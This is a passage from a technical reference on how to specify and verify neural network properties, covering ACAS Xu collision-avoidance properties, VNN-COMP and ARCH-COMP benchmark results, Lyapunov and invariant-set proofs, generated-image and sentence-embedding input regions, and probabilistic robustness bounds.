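| 3 | distance 1,500 to 1,800 ft; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980 ft/s; intruder's speed ≥ 960 ft/s | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | 42 proofs |
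| 7 | the entire input range, for one network | neither strong turn has the lowest score | timeout |
| 8 | distance ≤ 60,760 ft; θ from −π to −0.75π; ψ from −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 ft/s, for one network | "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | counterexample |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real defect. The network's advice for that input contradicted the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, and the developers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations. They planned to retrain the network.

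Property 2 covers the same distant, slow intruders as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. On reflection this behaviour was judged acceptable, which meant the requirement was wrong. Unlike local robustness, task specifications are open to this kind of mistake, because whoever writes them has to know what the system should do.

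VNN-COMP still uses these networks. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled every instance within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. In 2017 the proofs of property 1 alone took four and a half days.

The 47 counterexamples are not necessarily 47 hazards. Going by the 2017 results, at least 35 of them are violations of property 2. The competition also checks properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. Those networks handle encounters in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation, so repeating that advisory may well be right.

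A proof can also guarantee less safety than it seems to. Under property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and fly almost straight at each other with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by less than three degrees, so a network can satisfy the property without preventing a collision. Whether the system avoids collisions depends on the advice it gave earlier and on how the aircraft moved in response, which no property of a single network on a single input captures.

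Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network. The network was robust at a radius of 0.1 around three of the points, but around another it was not robust even at 0.05. They concluded that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for each point, which in effect means an engineer would have to judge what the task requires there.

### If-then ranges, monotonicity and physical limits

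Every ACAS Xu property requires the output to meet a certain condition if the inputs lie in certain ranges. The Collins Aerospace benchmark for estimating the remaining life of aircraft components includes similar properties, which require the estimate to fall within an expected range when the sensor readings are in given ranges. Wider input ranges make a property more useful but harder to prove.

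The Collins engineers also specify monotonicity, which means that moving an input in one direction never moves the output in the wrong direction. If a higher reading on sensor i indicates more wear, the requirement is that

f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and the other readings are equal.

A network with a small average error can still violate monotonicity, for instance by predicting a longer life as a bearing gets worse, which would give maintenance staff good reason to distrust it.

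The condition as written compares two runs of the network. Collins makes it local by fixing x at a recorded set of readings and shifting some of those readings by 5% to 20% to form x′. f(x) is then a known number, so an ordinary verifier only has to bound f(x′). In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances of the benchmark, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples across the three types of property.

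Proving monotonicity over the whole operating range is harder because both x and x′ vary, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once, with twice as many ReLUs. Roy and colleagues add that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB required merging the copies into one file, which stopped verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. The 2026 competition included a benchmark called monotonic ACAS Xu, written only in version 2.0. All 50 instances had counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe the benchmark's properties, and it isn't obvious that turn advice should be monotonic in anything, so the specification could be wrong.

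Some database components clearly need to be monotonic. A cardinality estimator predicts how many rows a query will return, which the database uses to plan its work. A larger input should give a larger estimate, and an estimator that breaks this rule can lead to a poor plan. For a learned index, which predicts where a record is stored, the specification is a bound on the error. It is written as a list of interval pairs, each requiring that any key in the first interval have a predicted position in the second. If the bound is proven, the database only has to search within that distance of the prediction.

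A VNN-COMP benchmark combines these components with networks that choose the quality of streamed video. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved all 194 instances, but the benchmark's designers had to simplify the systems first. A real learned index is a tree of small networks in which the first one selects the next. Verifiers handle this selection step poorly, so the designers trained one larger network to do the same work, and the proofs apply to that network rather than to the tree.

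In the power-grid benchmark the requirements come from physics. The network takes the electrical load at each point of a grid and predicts a solution to the AC optimal power flow problem, which is the problem of running the generators economically within the grid's limits. A good prediction has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- the power entering and leaving each node balances,
- no line carries more than its thermal limit,
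- each generator stays within its capacity,
- each voltage stays within its bounds.

A trained network will not meet these exactly, so the specification requires the worst violation to stay within a tolerance. VNN-LIB could not express the sines, cosines and products needed to compute the violation, so the designers added the calculation to the end of the network as extra layers. The combined network outputs the violation, and the verifier only has to bound that number. α,β-CROWN produced 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples on the 69 instances.

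However, this specification only partly reflects what the task requires. Its output property is a physical law, but its input region is still a small neighbourhood of one load profile, and its designers concede that the changes inside that region do not exactly match what physics allows. They also tuned the tolerances to adjust the problem's difficulty. A grid operator would need proofs that cover the realistic loads of a day, with tolerances taken from the equipment.

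### Lyapunov functions and safe sets

A controller requirement such as "the drone returns to a hover" concerns every future state, and nobody can check those one by one. A Lyapunov function reduces the requirement to a condition on a single step.

Take a system whose state is one number x, with 0 as the target. At each step the controller outputs u and the next state is x + u. Let the controller be u = −0.5x, so that the next state is 0.5x, and let V(x) = x². Then

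V(next state) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x².

This is negative for every x except 0, so this one inequality proves that V keeps falling from any nonzero start, however many steps the system takes. From x = 8, the system moves to 4, 2 and 1, while V goes from 64 to 16, 4 and 1.

In practice, engineers can prove the decrease only inside some bounded region, and the proof does not cover every starting point in that region. Suppose a system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, with V = x₁² + x₂², and V is proven to fall throughout the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), where V = 200, the system could jump to (13, 0), where V = 169 but the state is outside the box and the proof no longer applies. Starting points with V ≤ 100 are safe from this, because the whole disc V ≤ 100 lies inside the box and the state cannot leave the disc while V is falling.

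To check the decrease with a standard verifier, engineers fold the controller and the physics into one network. Write π for the controller, φ for a function that gives the next state, and define

g(x) = V(φ(x, π(x))) − V(x).

The combined network passes x to the controller, passes x and the controller's output to φ, applies V to the result, and subtracts V(x), computed from a copy of x that bypasses the other layers. This is an ordinary network with input x and output g(x), and the specification is that g(x) < 0 throughout the region. If V is also built from ReLUs, the whole combined network is a ReLU network. In the example, V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) would work as well as x².

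Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the folded network because x appears in it several times. For x between 1 and 2, the controller's output lies between −1 and −0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the next state between 0 and 1.5. The resulting upper bound on g is 1.5² − 1² = 1.25, although the true maximum is −0.75. Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces tightens the bound. On a piece from a to b, with a positive, the interval method proves that g is negative exactly when b < 1.5a. Twelve pieces are enough to cover x = 0.1 to x = 10, and twelve more cover the negative side.

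The pieces have to shrink as they approach 0, though, so no finite number of them can reach it. Verification problems of this kind therefore often leave out a small set around the target, which turns the region into a ring. The proof then shows that the system enters the small set after finitely many steps, but someone still has to check that it can't jump out again.

The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP uses such rings. Its network has just 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck proved any of the 80 instances. Each settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Size is therefore not the main obstacle. One likely difficulty is that V defines the region, so the region is not a box.

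Some tasks don't require convergence, only that the system never enters an unsafe state. A set of states is forward invariant if a system inside it is still inside at the next step. If the set contains no unsafe state, a system that starts there stays safe forever. In the one-dimensional example, say states beyond ±10 are unsafe. The set from −8 to 8 is forward invariant under u = −0.5x, which maps it to the range from −4 to 4. It is also forward invariant under u = −2x, which makes the next state −x. Started at 8, this second system alternates between 8 and −8 forever, so it is safe but not Lyapunov stable in the sense used here, which requires convergence.

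For realistic systems, a second neural network h can define the set as the states where h(x) ≤ 0. A verifier then has to prove, over the whole state space, that every state with h(x) ≤ 0 meets the safety constraint and is followed by a state that also has h ≤ 0. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve consists of such problems, which have two to six state variables and already include the dynamics and the controller. Three tools settled all 12 instances, six of which had counterexamples.

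A counterexample in these problems shows only that the particular h or V fails as a proof. The controller may still be safe, and a different function might work for it.

### Following the whole loop

Without a suitable V or h, a verifier can bound the states the system can reach over a fixed time. It starts with the set of possible initial states, bounds the controller's output on that set, uses the equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeats. At each step it checks whether the set meets the requirement.

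Errors compound in this process. If the one-dimensional system starts anywhere between 8 and 10, its true range after one step is 4 to 5, but interval arithmetic gives 3 to 6 because it treats x and u as unrelated. Each step halves the width of the true range but increases the computed width by half. After ten steps, the true width is about 0.002 and the computed width is about 115. Serious tools therefore use representations that track how the controller's output depends on the state, such as polynomials with an error bound.

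An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, compares these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller. Its specification requires that when the car ahead brakes suddenly, the gap stays above 10 plus 1.4 times the controlled car's speed for the next five seconds. This is far more useful than the bounds on acceleration in the example at the start of this reference. All four tools proved it, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

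Other systems were harder:

| System | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | settle at a target altitude within 5 s | two proofs, one tool undecided |
| Airplane | keep sideways position and angles within limits for 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Robot, standard controller | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | two proofs, one tool failed |
| Robot, robustly trained controller | the same | four proofs |
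| Docking spacecraft | obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | two tools undecided |

The robot example gives some support to the norm-ball tradition. Its second controller was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which is a form of robust training. The tool CORA verified this controller in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard one. Robustness can therefore be worth having even when the goal is to certify a different property.

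ARCH-COMP also includes VerticalCAS, a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending at one of four speeds. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. Pilots can respond to the same advice more or less sharply, so the tools used two fixed patterns of response.

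| Initial descent | Middle response | Response that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

The second row describes a property of the loop that could not be found by analyzing the networks alone. Suppose the advice from the first second is not to descend. A pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and pulls up with the middle permitted acceleration keeps at least 102 feet of separation. With the gentlest permitted acceleration, the separation falls to just under 98 feet.

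The violations in the last two rows, however, are weak evidence about the networks. At 25.5 feet per second, the aircraft is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds under the benchmark's equations, even if the pilot pulls up as hard as permitted from the start, so no advice could have met the requirement. A violation is also not a near miss, because the ten seconds end 15 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. The original specification requires proofs to cover every sequence of pilot choices, but these proofs do not, because the tools fixed the pilot's pattern of response.

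In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions in closed loop. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead to one. Even with the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the aircraft collide. Most of the ten properties hold for these networks, which had by then been the standard example of neural network verification for five years.

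A weakness of closed-loop proofs is that they depend on the model of everything outside the network. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range on time when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the requirement. Both results are correct because they concern different systems.

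Scale is the other limitation. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, whereas VNN-COMP includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of settled problems has hardly changed since 2025, although the tool JuliaReach got considerably faster on several of them. JuliaReach could still prove the quadrotor's behaviour only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

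### Standards and aviation guidance

Collins says it is interested because aviation authorities require high-assurance methods before they approve safety-critical functions, and a manufacturer has to show that a trained network contains no unintended behaviour. In 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on how proofs could contribute.

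EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for applicants, who have to define the system's operating conditions and verify that the trained model is stable across all of them and robust in adverse conditions. These objectives combine the two traditions, since the property resembles output stability but the region is the operating range. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, focuses on robustness. It gives a methodology for selecting and applying formal methods rather than a list of requirements that every network must meet. Under both documents, the engineer still has to decide what to prove.

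### Images and text

One objection is that this approach works only where someone can write the requirement down. Nobody can write inequalities on pixel values that pick out photographs containing a pedestrian, or rules on characters that pick out sentences asking for medical advice. Without a precise definition of the inputs a network will encounter, researchers fall back on norm balls, which are small regions around known data points.

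One reply is to keep the simple input region but choose a better output property. A VNN-COMP benchmark for object detection does this by allowing the detector's outputs to change in any way, provided that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 66 of the 72 instances. The property is closer to what a driver needs than a requirement that no output changes, but the input changes are still small pixel perturbations.

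A requirement can also be stated in terms of a numerical representation of the input. The safeNLP benchmark is based on an EU law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. A small classifier has to recognise such questions however the user phrases them. The designers generated variants of each question by altering characters, altering words or rewording it completely. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing all the variants of one question became an input region. The classifier must recognise every point in the box as such a question. A second dataset does the same for medical questions.

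Of the 1,080 instances, 418 have proofs and 662 have counterexamples. It is hard to say how serious the counterexamples are, because most points in a 30-dimensional box do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not match any question a user could ask. A user may also choose a wording that falls outside the box, and the proofs do not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a problem as people understand it and the numbers a network works with.

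Camera-based controllers offer a more promising way around the gap. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generative model generates the camera view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position and heading on the taxiway. Attaching that model in front of the controller allows the input region to be a range of physical states again.

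## The case for input regions built from realistic changes

Advocates of realistic input regions argue that a certificate should cover the changes that happen to a network's inputs in practice. For example, a robot's camera drifts and tilts, fog hides part of a road, and people phrase the same question in hundreds of ways. The output property can stay simple, usually that the class does not change, but the input region is hard to describe.

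Norm balls describe most of these changes badly. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge in it, so many pixel values change a lot even though the picture shows the same thing. Certifying a network on every possible image does not work either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that this always produces counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts reject as too far from anything a camera records.

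Researchers have three main ways to build a region between these extremes. They can use a formula for the change, train a generative model to imitate it, or draw a box around the numerical representations of altered inputs.

### Rotation and camera movement

A three-by-three image is black except for one white pixel just right of the centre. Rotating the image by 45 degrees moves the white spot into the corner pixel above. For simplicity, we assume that after a fraction t of the turn, the original pixel has the value 1 − t and the corner pixel has the value t. The two values therefore add up to 1 in every rotated image.

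The smallest box around these images lets each pixel range from 0 to 1 independently. It contains (0, 0), where the spot has vanished, and (1, 1), where there are two spots. The rotated images form a line across the box, so a random point in the box has zero probability of being one of them. An L-infinity ball is worse, because it needs a radius of 1 to reach the fully turned image, and a ball of that size contains every possible image.

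A proof for the whole box also covers the line, but the extra images in the box can make a proof impossible. Suppose a network adds the two pixels, and the property is that the total stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Every rotation satisfies this property. Given the box, a verifier would correctly return (0, 0) as a counterexample, though no rotation produces it.

The solution is to make t the input. An extra layer computes the pixels from t, and the input region is the range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic over the whole range still produces the same box, but the verifier can now split t. If it splits the range into n equal pieces, the computed bounds on the total are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n for each piece, so five pieces are enough to prove the property.

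The VNN-COMP benchmark MetaRoom applies the idea, in a simplified form, to a camera moving indoors. It projects a dense three-dimensional point cloud of a room into the image that a camera would take from a given position. A classifier has to name the object in the image, out of 20 possible labels. The camera moves along one axis by up to about 0.00001 metres, or turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees. The input region is a box formed from the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement, so it also contains images that the movement would not produce.

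Ladner and colleagues report 2026 results in which three tools settled 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Each counterexample could mean either that the classifier's prediction changes when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, or that the verifier found an image that no camera position produces. Since only one number describes the movement, running the classifier on many closely spaced positions would probably show which explanation is correct in most cases.

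The proofs are sound but cover very little. Each region spans 0.00002 metres, so it would take 500 of them to cover one centimetre of movement along one axis, and 125 million to cover a centimetre in all three directions. The proofs also apply only if nothing in the room changes, including the lighting.

### Generated images

Changes in weather, lighting and the wear of road markings have no convenient formula, but researchers can train a generative model to imitate them. The model takes latent variables as input, which are numbers with no preset meaning that it learns to use to vary its output. Joining the generator to the network under test gives one larger network, and the input region is a small range for each latent variable.

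One VNN-COMP benchmark builds its input regions from realistic distortions of handwritten MNIST digits. A generator takes an undistorted digit and a description of a shear, which slants the digit, and returns the distorted digit for a classifier to recognise. The combined network has 792 inputs. The 784 pixels of the undistorted digit stay fixed, while the eight latent variables that describe the shear range over a small ball around a typical distortion. Six tools settled all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

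Shear has a formula, so an engineer who cared only about slanted digits would not need a generator. The benchmark is better understood as a test of a method intended for changes that have no formula.

The taxiing-aircraft controller is closer to a real use. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on its right wing, each shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The safety requirement concerns this state, but the network receives only the image.

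The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the two state variables and two latent variables. The latent variables are meant to capture differences between places along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Standard image generators use layers that most verifiers cannot handle, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network to copy the output of a standard generator, then attached this network to the controller.

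The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, which makes closed-loop verification feasible. The researchers divided the range of states into a 128 × 128 grid of 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over all the latent values and used those bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with its heading within 10 degrees of straight, gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The starting states for which they could not prove that the aircraft would remain on the runway were near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards.

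A VNN-COMP benchmark checks a more modest property of the same combined network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, and the benchmark checks that the true output stays within a stated margin of each formula. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

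All these proofs cover only generated images. To check how well these represent the simulator's images, Katz, Corso and colleagues took each training image and searched for the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. For the generator they used, the worst mismatch was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator, trained differently, produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line. A verifier could have proved the controller safe with that generator too, but the proof would not have covered any image in which a dash was visible.

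This check uses only the images that the generator was trained on, which all come from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

The VNN-COMP image generator that takes a distance and four noise values gives some evidence of how far generators can be trusted. It is meant to draw a road scene with a vehicle at the requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate falls within a range slightly wider than the range of requested distances. The best tools found counterexamples in 12 of the 21 instances and proofs in 8. In each of the 12, either the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged it. If a generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance, a proof about "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" applies to pictures of a vehicle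 at some other distance.

### Boxes around reworded sentences

Text is harder because sentences do not vary continuously. No sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?". Researchers therefore convert sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers in which sentences with similar meanings should lie close together, and build the region there. The safeNLP benchmark, for example, uses boxes as its regions.

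*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the benchmark, measured how useful such regions are by counting both the regions that a verifier could prove and the newly generated rewordings that landed inside a region. The table compares cubes of a fixed size around each sentence with boxes fitted to its variants. The network had no special training, and the verifier was ERAN, which is incomplete.

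| Questions | Region around each sentence | Regions proved | New rewordings inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | cube, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| "Are you a robot?" | cube, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| "Are you a robot?" | box around word changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | cube, ±0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | cube, ±0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | box around rewritten sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

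The small cubes have excellent proof rates but are almost useless, because only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings of medical questions fell inside any of them. Choosing regions by proof rate alone would mean choosing the worst ones in the table.

The fitted boxes do better on both measures than the larger cubes. For the robot questions, the boxes and cubes have about the same volume, so the improvement comes from the boxes' shape. The boxes are also tighter because they are rotated to line up with the directions in which the sentences differ most.

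Most of the remaining failures on medical questions came from the network and the verifier. Casadio and colleagues retrained the network on the worst points they could find inside the boxes, and α,β-CROWN then verified 88.41% of the boxes. The competition's networks were also trained this way, yet 61% of its specifications have counterexamples. The competition's boxes are probably larger than Casadio and colleagues' because each encloses character changes, word changes and full rewrites together.

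The last column of the table makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. It counts rewordings that fall inside any region, including regions the verifier did not verify. The new rewordings also come from the same kinds of automatic edits that the researchers used to build the regions, so they may be more likely to fall inside them than what users type.

Even so, the boxes for the robot questions contain nearly half of the new rewordings but fill less than 10⁻²² percent of the space that encloses the training sentences.

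A more serious problem is that a box can contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When a language model rephrased a message asking whether the user was chatting to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If its embedding lies in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. They consider it tolerable in a filter for sensitive questions, where it causes an occasional needless refusal. In a box meant to contain only safe sentences, the same error would guarantee that a dangerous sentence gets through.

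Kezins (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, takes a similar approach to guardrail classifiers, which screen the prompts that people send to language models. The regions enclose the classifier's internal representations of known harmful prompts, taken just before its final step, a sigmoid. Because a sigmoid always rises with its input, checking a region's worst point is enough to determine, exactly and very quickly, whether the whole region passes. Kezins tested classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every configuration of box-shaped regions contained a counterexample, even though all three classifiers scored well on ordinary tests.

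Kezins calls these safety holes, but each counterexample is a point in the space of internal representations, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Still, none of the regions tried was certified, despite high test scores. Finding a prompt whose representation is close to a counterexample would be much stronger evidence of a hole.

### Learning the input condition

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never steers far to the left". Their network, which Audi developed, takes a camera image and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. The output property is a simple inequality, but there is no formula in terms of pixels for the input condition that the road bends right.

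A second, small network learns to recognise right-hand bends from examples that people have labelled. It takes as input the neuron values in one of the main network's last layers, rather than the image. The verifier then looks for a set of neuron values that makes the small network report a right-hand bend and the main network steer far left. If there is none, no image can cause that combination, so the verifier does not have to analyse the many earlier layers.

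The region is too large if the neurons can take any value, so Cheng and colleagues restricted each neuron to the range observed on the training images. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes they always stay in that range. A monitor in the car raises a warning when a value falls outside its range. Cheng and colleagues often had to record the differences between neighbouring neurons as well, because separate ranges allowed too many combinations of values.

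They used images from one section of a German motorway to prove that the network never steers far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a bend, which is the likelier mistake, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. The recogniser also failed for some conditions. For example, it did little better than chance at detecting traffic in the next lane, probably because the main network had discarded that information by its last layers.

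The proof also depends on the recogniser being right about every image. If the recogniser misses a bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues suggest stating the result with a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the recogniser misses it. For instance, if 20% of images show right-hand bends and the recogniser misses 2% of those, γ is 0.4%.

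### Whether similarity can be specified

Mangal and colleagues doubt that this programme can succeed in general. They think nobody can define when two arbitrary images are similar in meaning precisely enough to certify anything, and that a model trained to measure similarity is no substitute for a definition because an attacker can fool it along with the classifier.

This argument largely does not apply to camera movement. A specification for one named change does not need a general theory of similarity. Geometry determines the region, and the only judgement needed is that an object keeps its label when the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre. Norm balls rely on the same sort of judgement, since someone has to decide that no change of size ε alters the true class.

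A judge has to assess whatever image an attacker supplies, and its assessment can be wrong. A generator avoids this problem because it defines a set of images and the verifier checks all of them, so the proof holds for that set whatever an attacker does. It is still uncertain whether the set contains the images that the network will encounter, which matters just as much to an engineer deciding whether an aircraft may steer itself.

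The recogniser for road images is the kind of judge that Mangal and colleagues criticise. If someone altered a picture of a bend so that the recogniser missed it, the proof would no longer cover that picture, and the monitor would raise no warning if the neuron values stayed within their usual ranges. The objection is weaker when the changes come from weather or wear, because nobody is then searching for the recogniser's mistakes, and its miss rate on new images is a reasonable guide to how often it will fail.

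Norm balls could help close the gap between generated and real images. If every real image lies within a distance r of some generated one, a proof that covers a ball of radius r around every generated image also covers the real images. Katz, Corso and colleagues compared generators by searching for the generated image closest to each training image, and these distances show how large r must be to cover the training images. They suggested combining generated changes with added noise as a next step. Choosing an r that holds for images nobody has collected yet is hard, and in 2024 ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak still knew of no established way to model the full range of images that a deployed system might encounter.

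## The case for bounding how often a network fails

A deterministic guarantee is lost if even one input in the region breaks the property, however unlikely that input is. Some researchers think this is the wrong standard when inputs vary by chance, as they do when a sensor is noisy or a camera vibrates. Nobody picks the worst input in those cases, and an engineer mostly wants to know how often the network will fail. A counterexample doesn't show this, because it could be one of a handful or one of billions.

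The usual specification for this purpose is probabilistic robustness. It sets a tolerance κ and requires that

P(f(x) breaks the property) ≤ κ

when x is drawn from a chosen distribution over the input region. If that distribution is uniform, this probability is the share of the region's volume where the property fails.

The small network with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how bounding the failure rate differs from requiring local robustness. In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.6 around (1, 0.5), x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and x₂ from −0.1 to 1.1. The network keeps its predicted class except where x₂ is zero or negative, which is a strip of height 0.1 in a square of side 1.2. It is therefore not locally robust at this radius, but it fails on only 1/12 of the ball, or about 8.3%. This satisfies a specification that allows failure on up to 10% of the ball, but not one that allows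 only 5%.

The failure probability depends on both the network and the input distribution. If the inputs follow a normal distribution around (1, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, the failure probability drops to about 0.6%. If a faulty sensor always reports x₂ 0.55 too low, an input that should be (1, 0.5) arrives as (1, −0.05), and the network gets it wrong every time.

Some requirements are defined in terms of probabilities. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give the example of demographic parity, a fairness rule for decisions such as hiring. In a common version, the probability of a "yes" for a disadvantaged group must be at least 80% of the probability for the advantaged group. No single applicant can be a counterexample to this rule, so a verifier has to bound the probabilities.

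### Between the average case and the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the error at the worst point found in a ball around each training input, which makes networks harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered inputs. As a compromise, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed counting an image as a failure only if more than a share κ of the random changes in its ball cause a mistake. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of the loss of accuracy in worst-case training, so ignoring them should recover most of it.

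The training method draws random changes to each image and minimises the average loss over the fraction κ of changes with the highest loss. This average, which finance researchers call conditional value at risk, is easier to minimise than the share of changes that fail. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that pass at κ = 1% |
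|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method was nearly as accurate as ordinary training, and its 88.55% was 5.65 points above the best of the nine other methods compared. But under attack it did no better than ordinary training.

High-dimensional geometry explains how 88.55% and 0.71% can describe the same network. Consider a linear classifier that adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each weighted by 1 or −1. An attacker who can change every value by ε can move the score by 3,072ε. A random change moves it much less because most of the changes to individual values cancel out. The standard deviation of the movement is 32ε, and only 1% of random changes push the score more than about 74ε towards the decision boundary. Resisting 99% of the changes therefore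 takes about 1/41 of the margin needed to resist all of them. For this classifier, a 1% tolerance at radius 8/255 is equivalent to ordinary local robustness at about 0.2/255.

Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers and L2 balls, with two classes that each follow a normal distribution. For any κ above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while at κ = 0 it does not. They present this as an advantage, since a classifier can be robust to nearly all changes with almost no loss of accuracy. It also suggests that the requirement gets weaker as dimensions are added, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for the bad inputs.

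The last column of the table contains estimates rather than certificates. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that the method used to produce these estimates tests 100 random changes per image and treats the observed failure rate as the true one. If a network fails on 2% of the changes around an image, it will fail on at most one of 100 random changes about 40% of the time, and the image will then wrongly pass at κ = 1%.

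### Adding up proved regions

One way to certify a failure rate is to extend branch and bound. The verifier splits the region into pieces and tries to prove that the property holds throughout each piece, or that it fails throughout. The total probability of the failing pieces is a lower bound on the failure rate. Adding the probability of the undecided pieces gives an upper bound. The verifier then splits the undecided pieces further.

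In the two-input example, the verifier can cut the square into vertical columns of width w. Within each column, interval arithmetic proves that the property holds where x₂ is above w/2 and fails where x₂ is below −w/2, which leaves a strip of height w undecided. With 12 columns, the failure rate must lie between 4.2% and 12.5%. With 60, it must lie between 7.5% and 9.2%, which proves that the network meets the 10% tolerance. These bounds have no sampling error, and the verifier can stop at any point and still report valid lower and upper bounds.

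Boetius and colleagues built this into a tool called PV and tested it on ACAS Xu networks under property 2, with uniformly distributed inputs. They ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The two numbers that identify each network stand for the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The exact rates come from an older tool, ProVe_SLR, which ran on faster hardware.

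| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Bounds after 10 s | Bounds after 1 min | Bounds after 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
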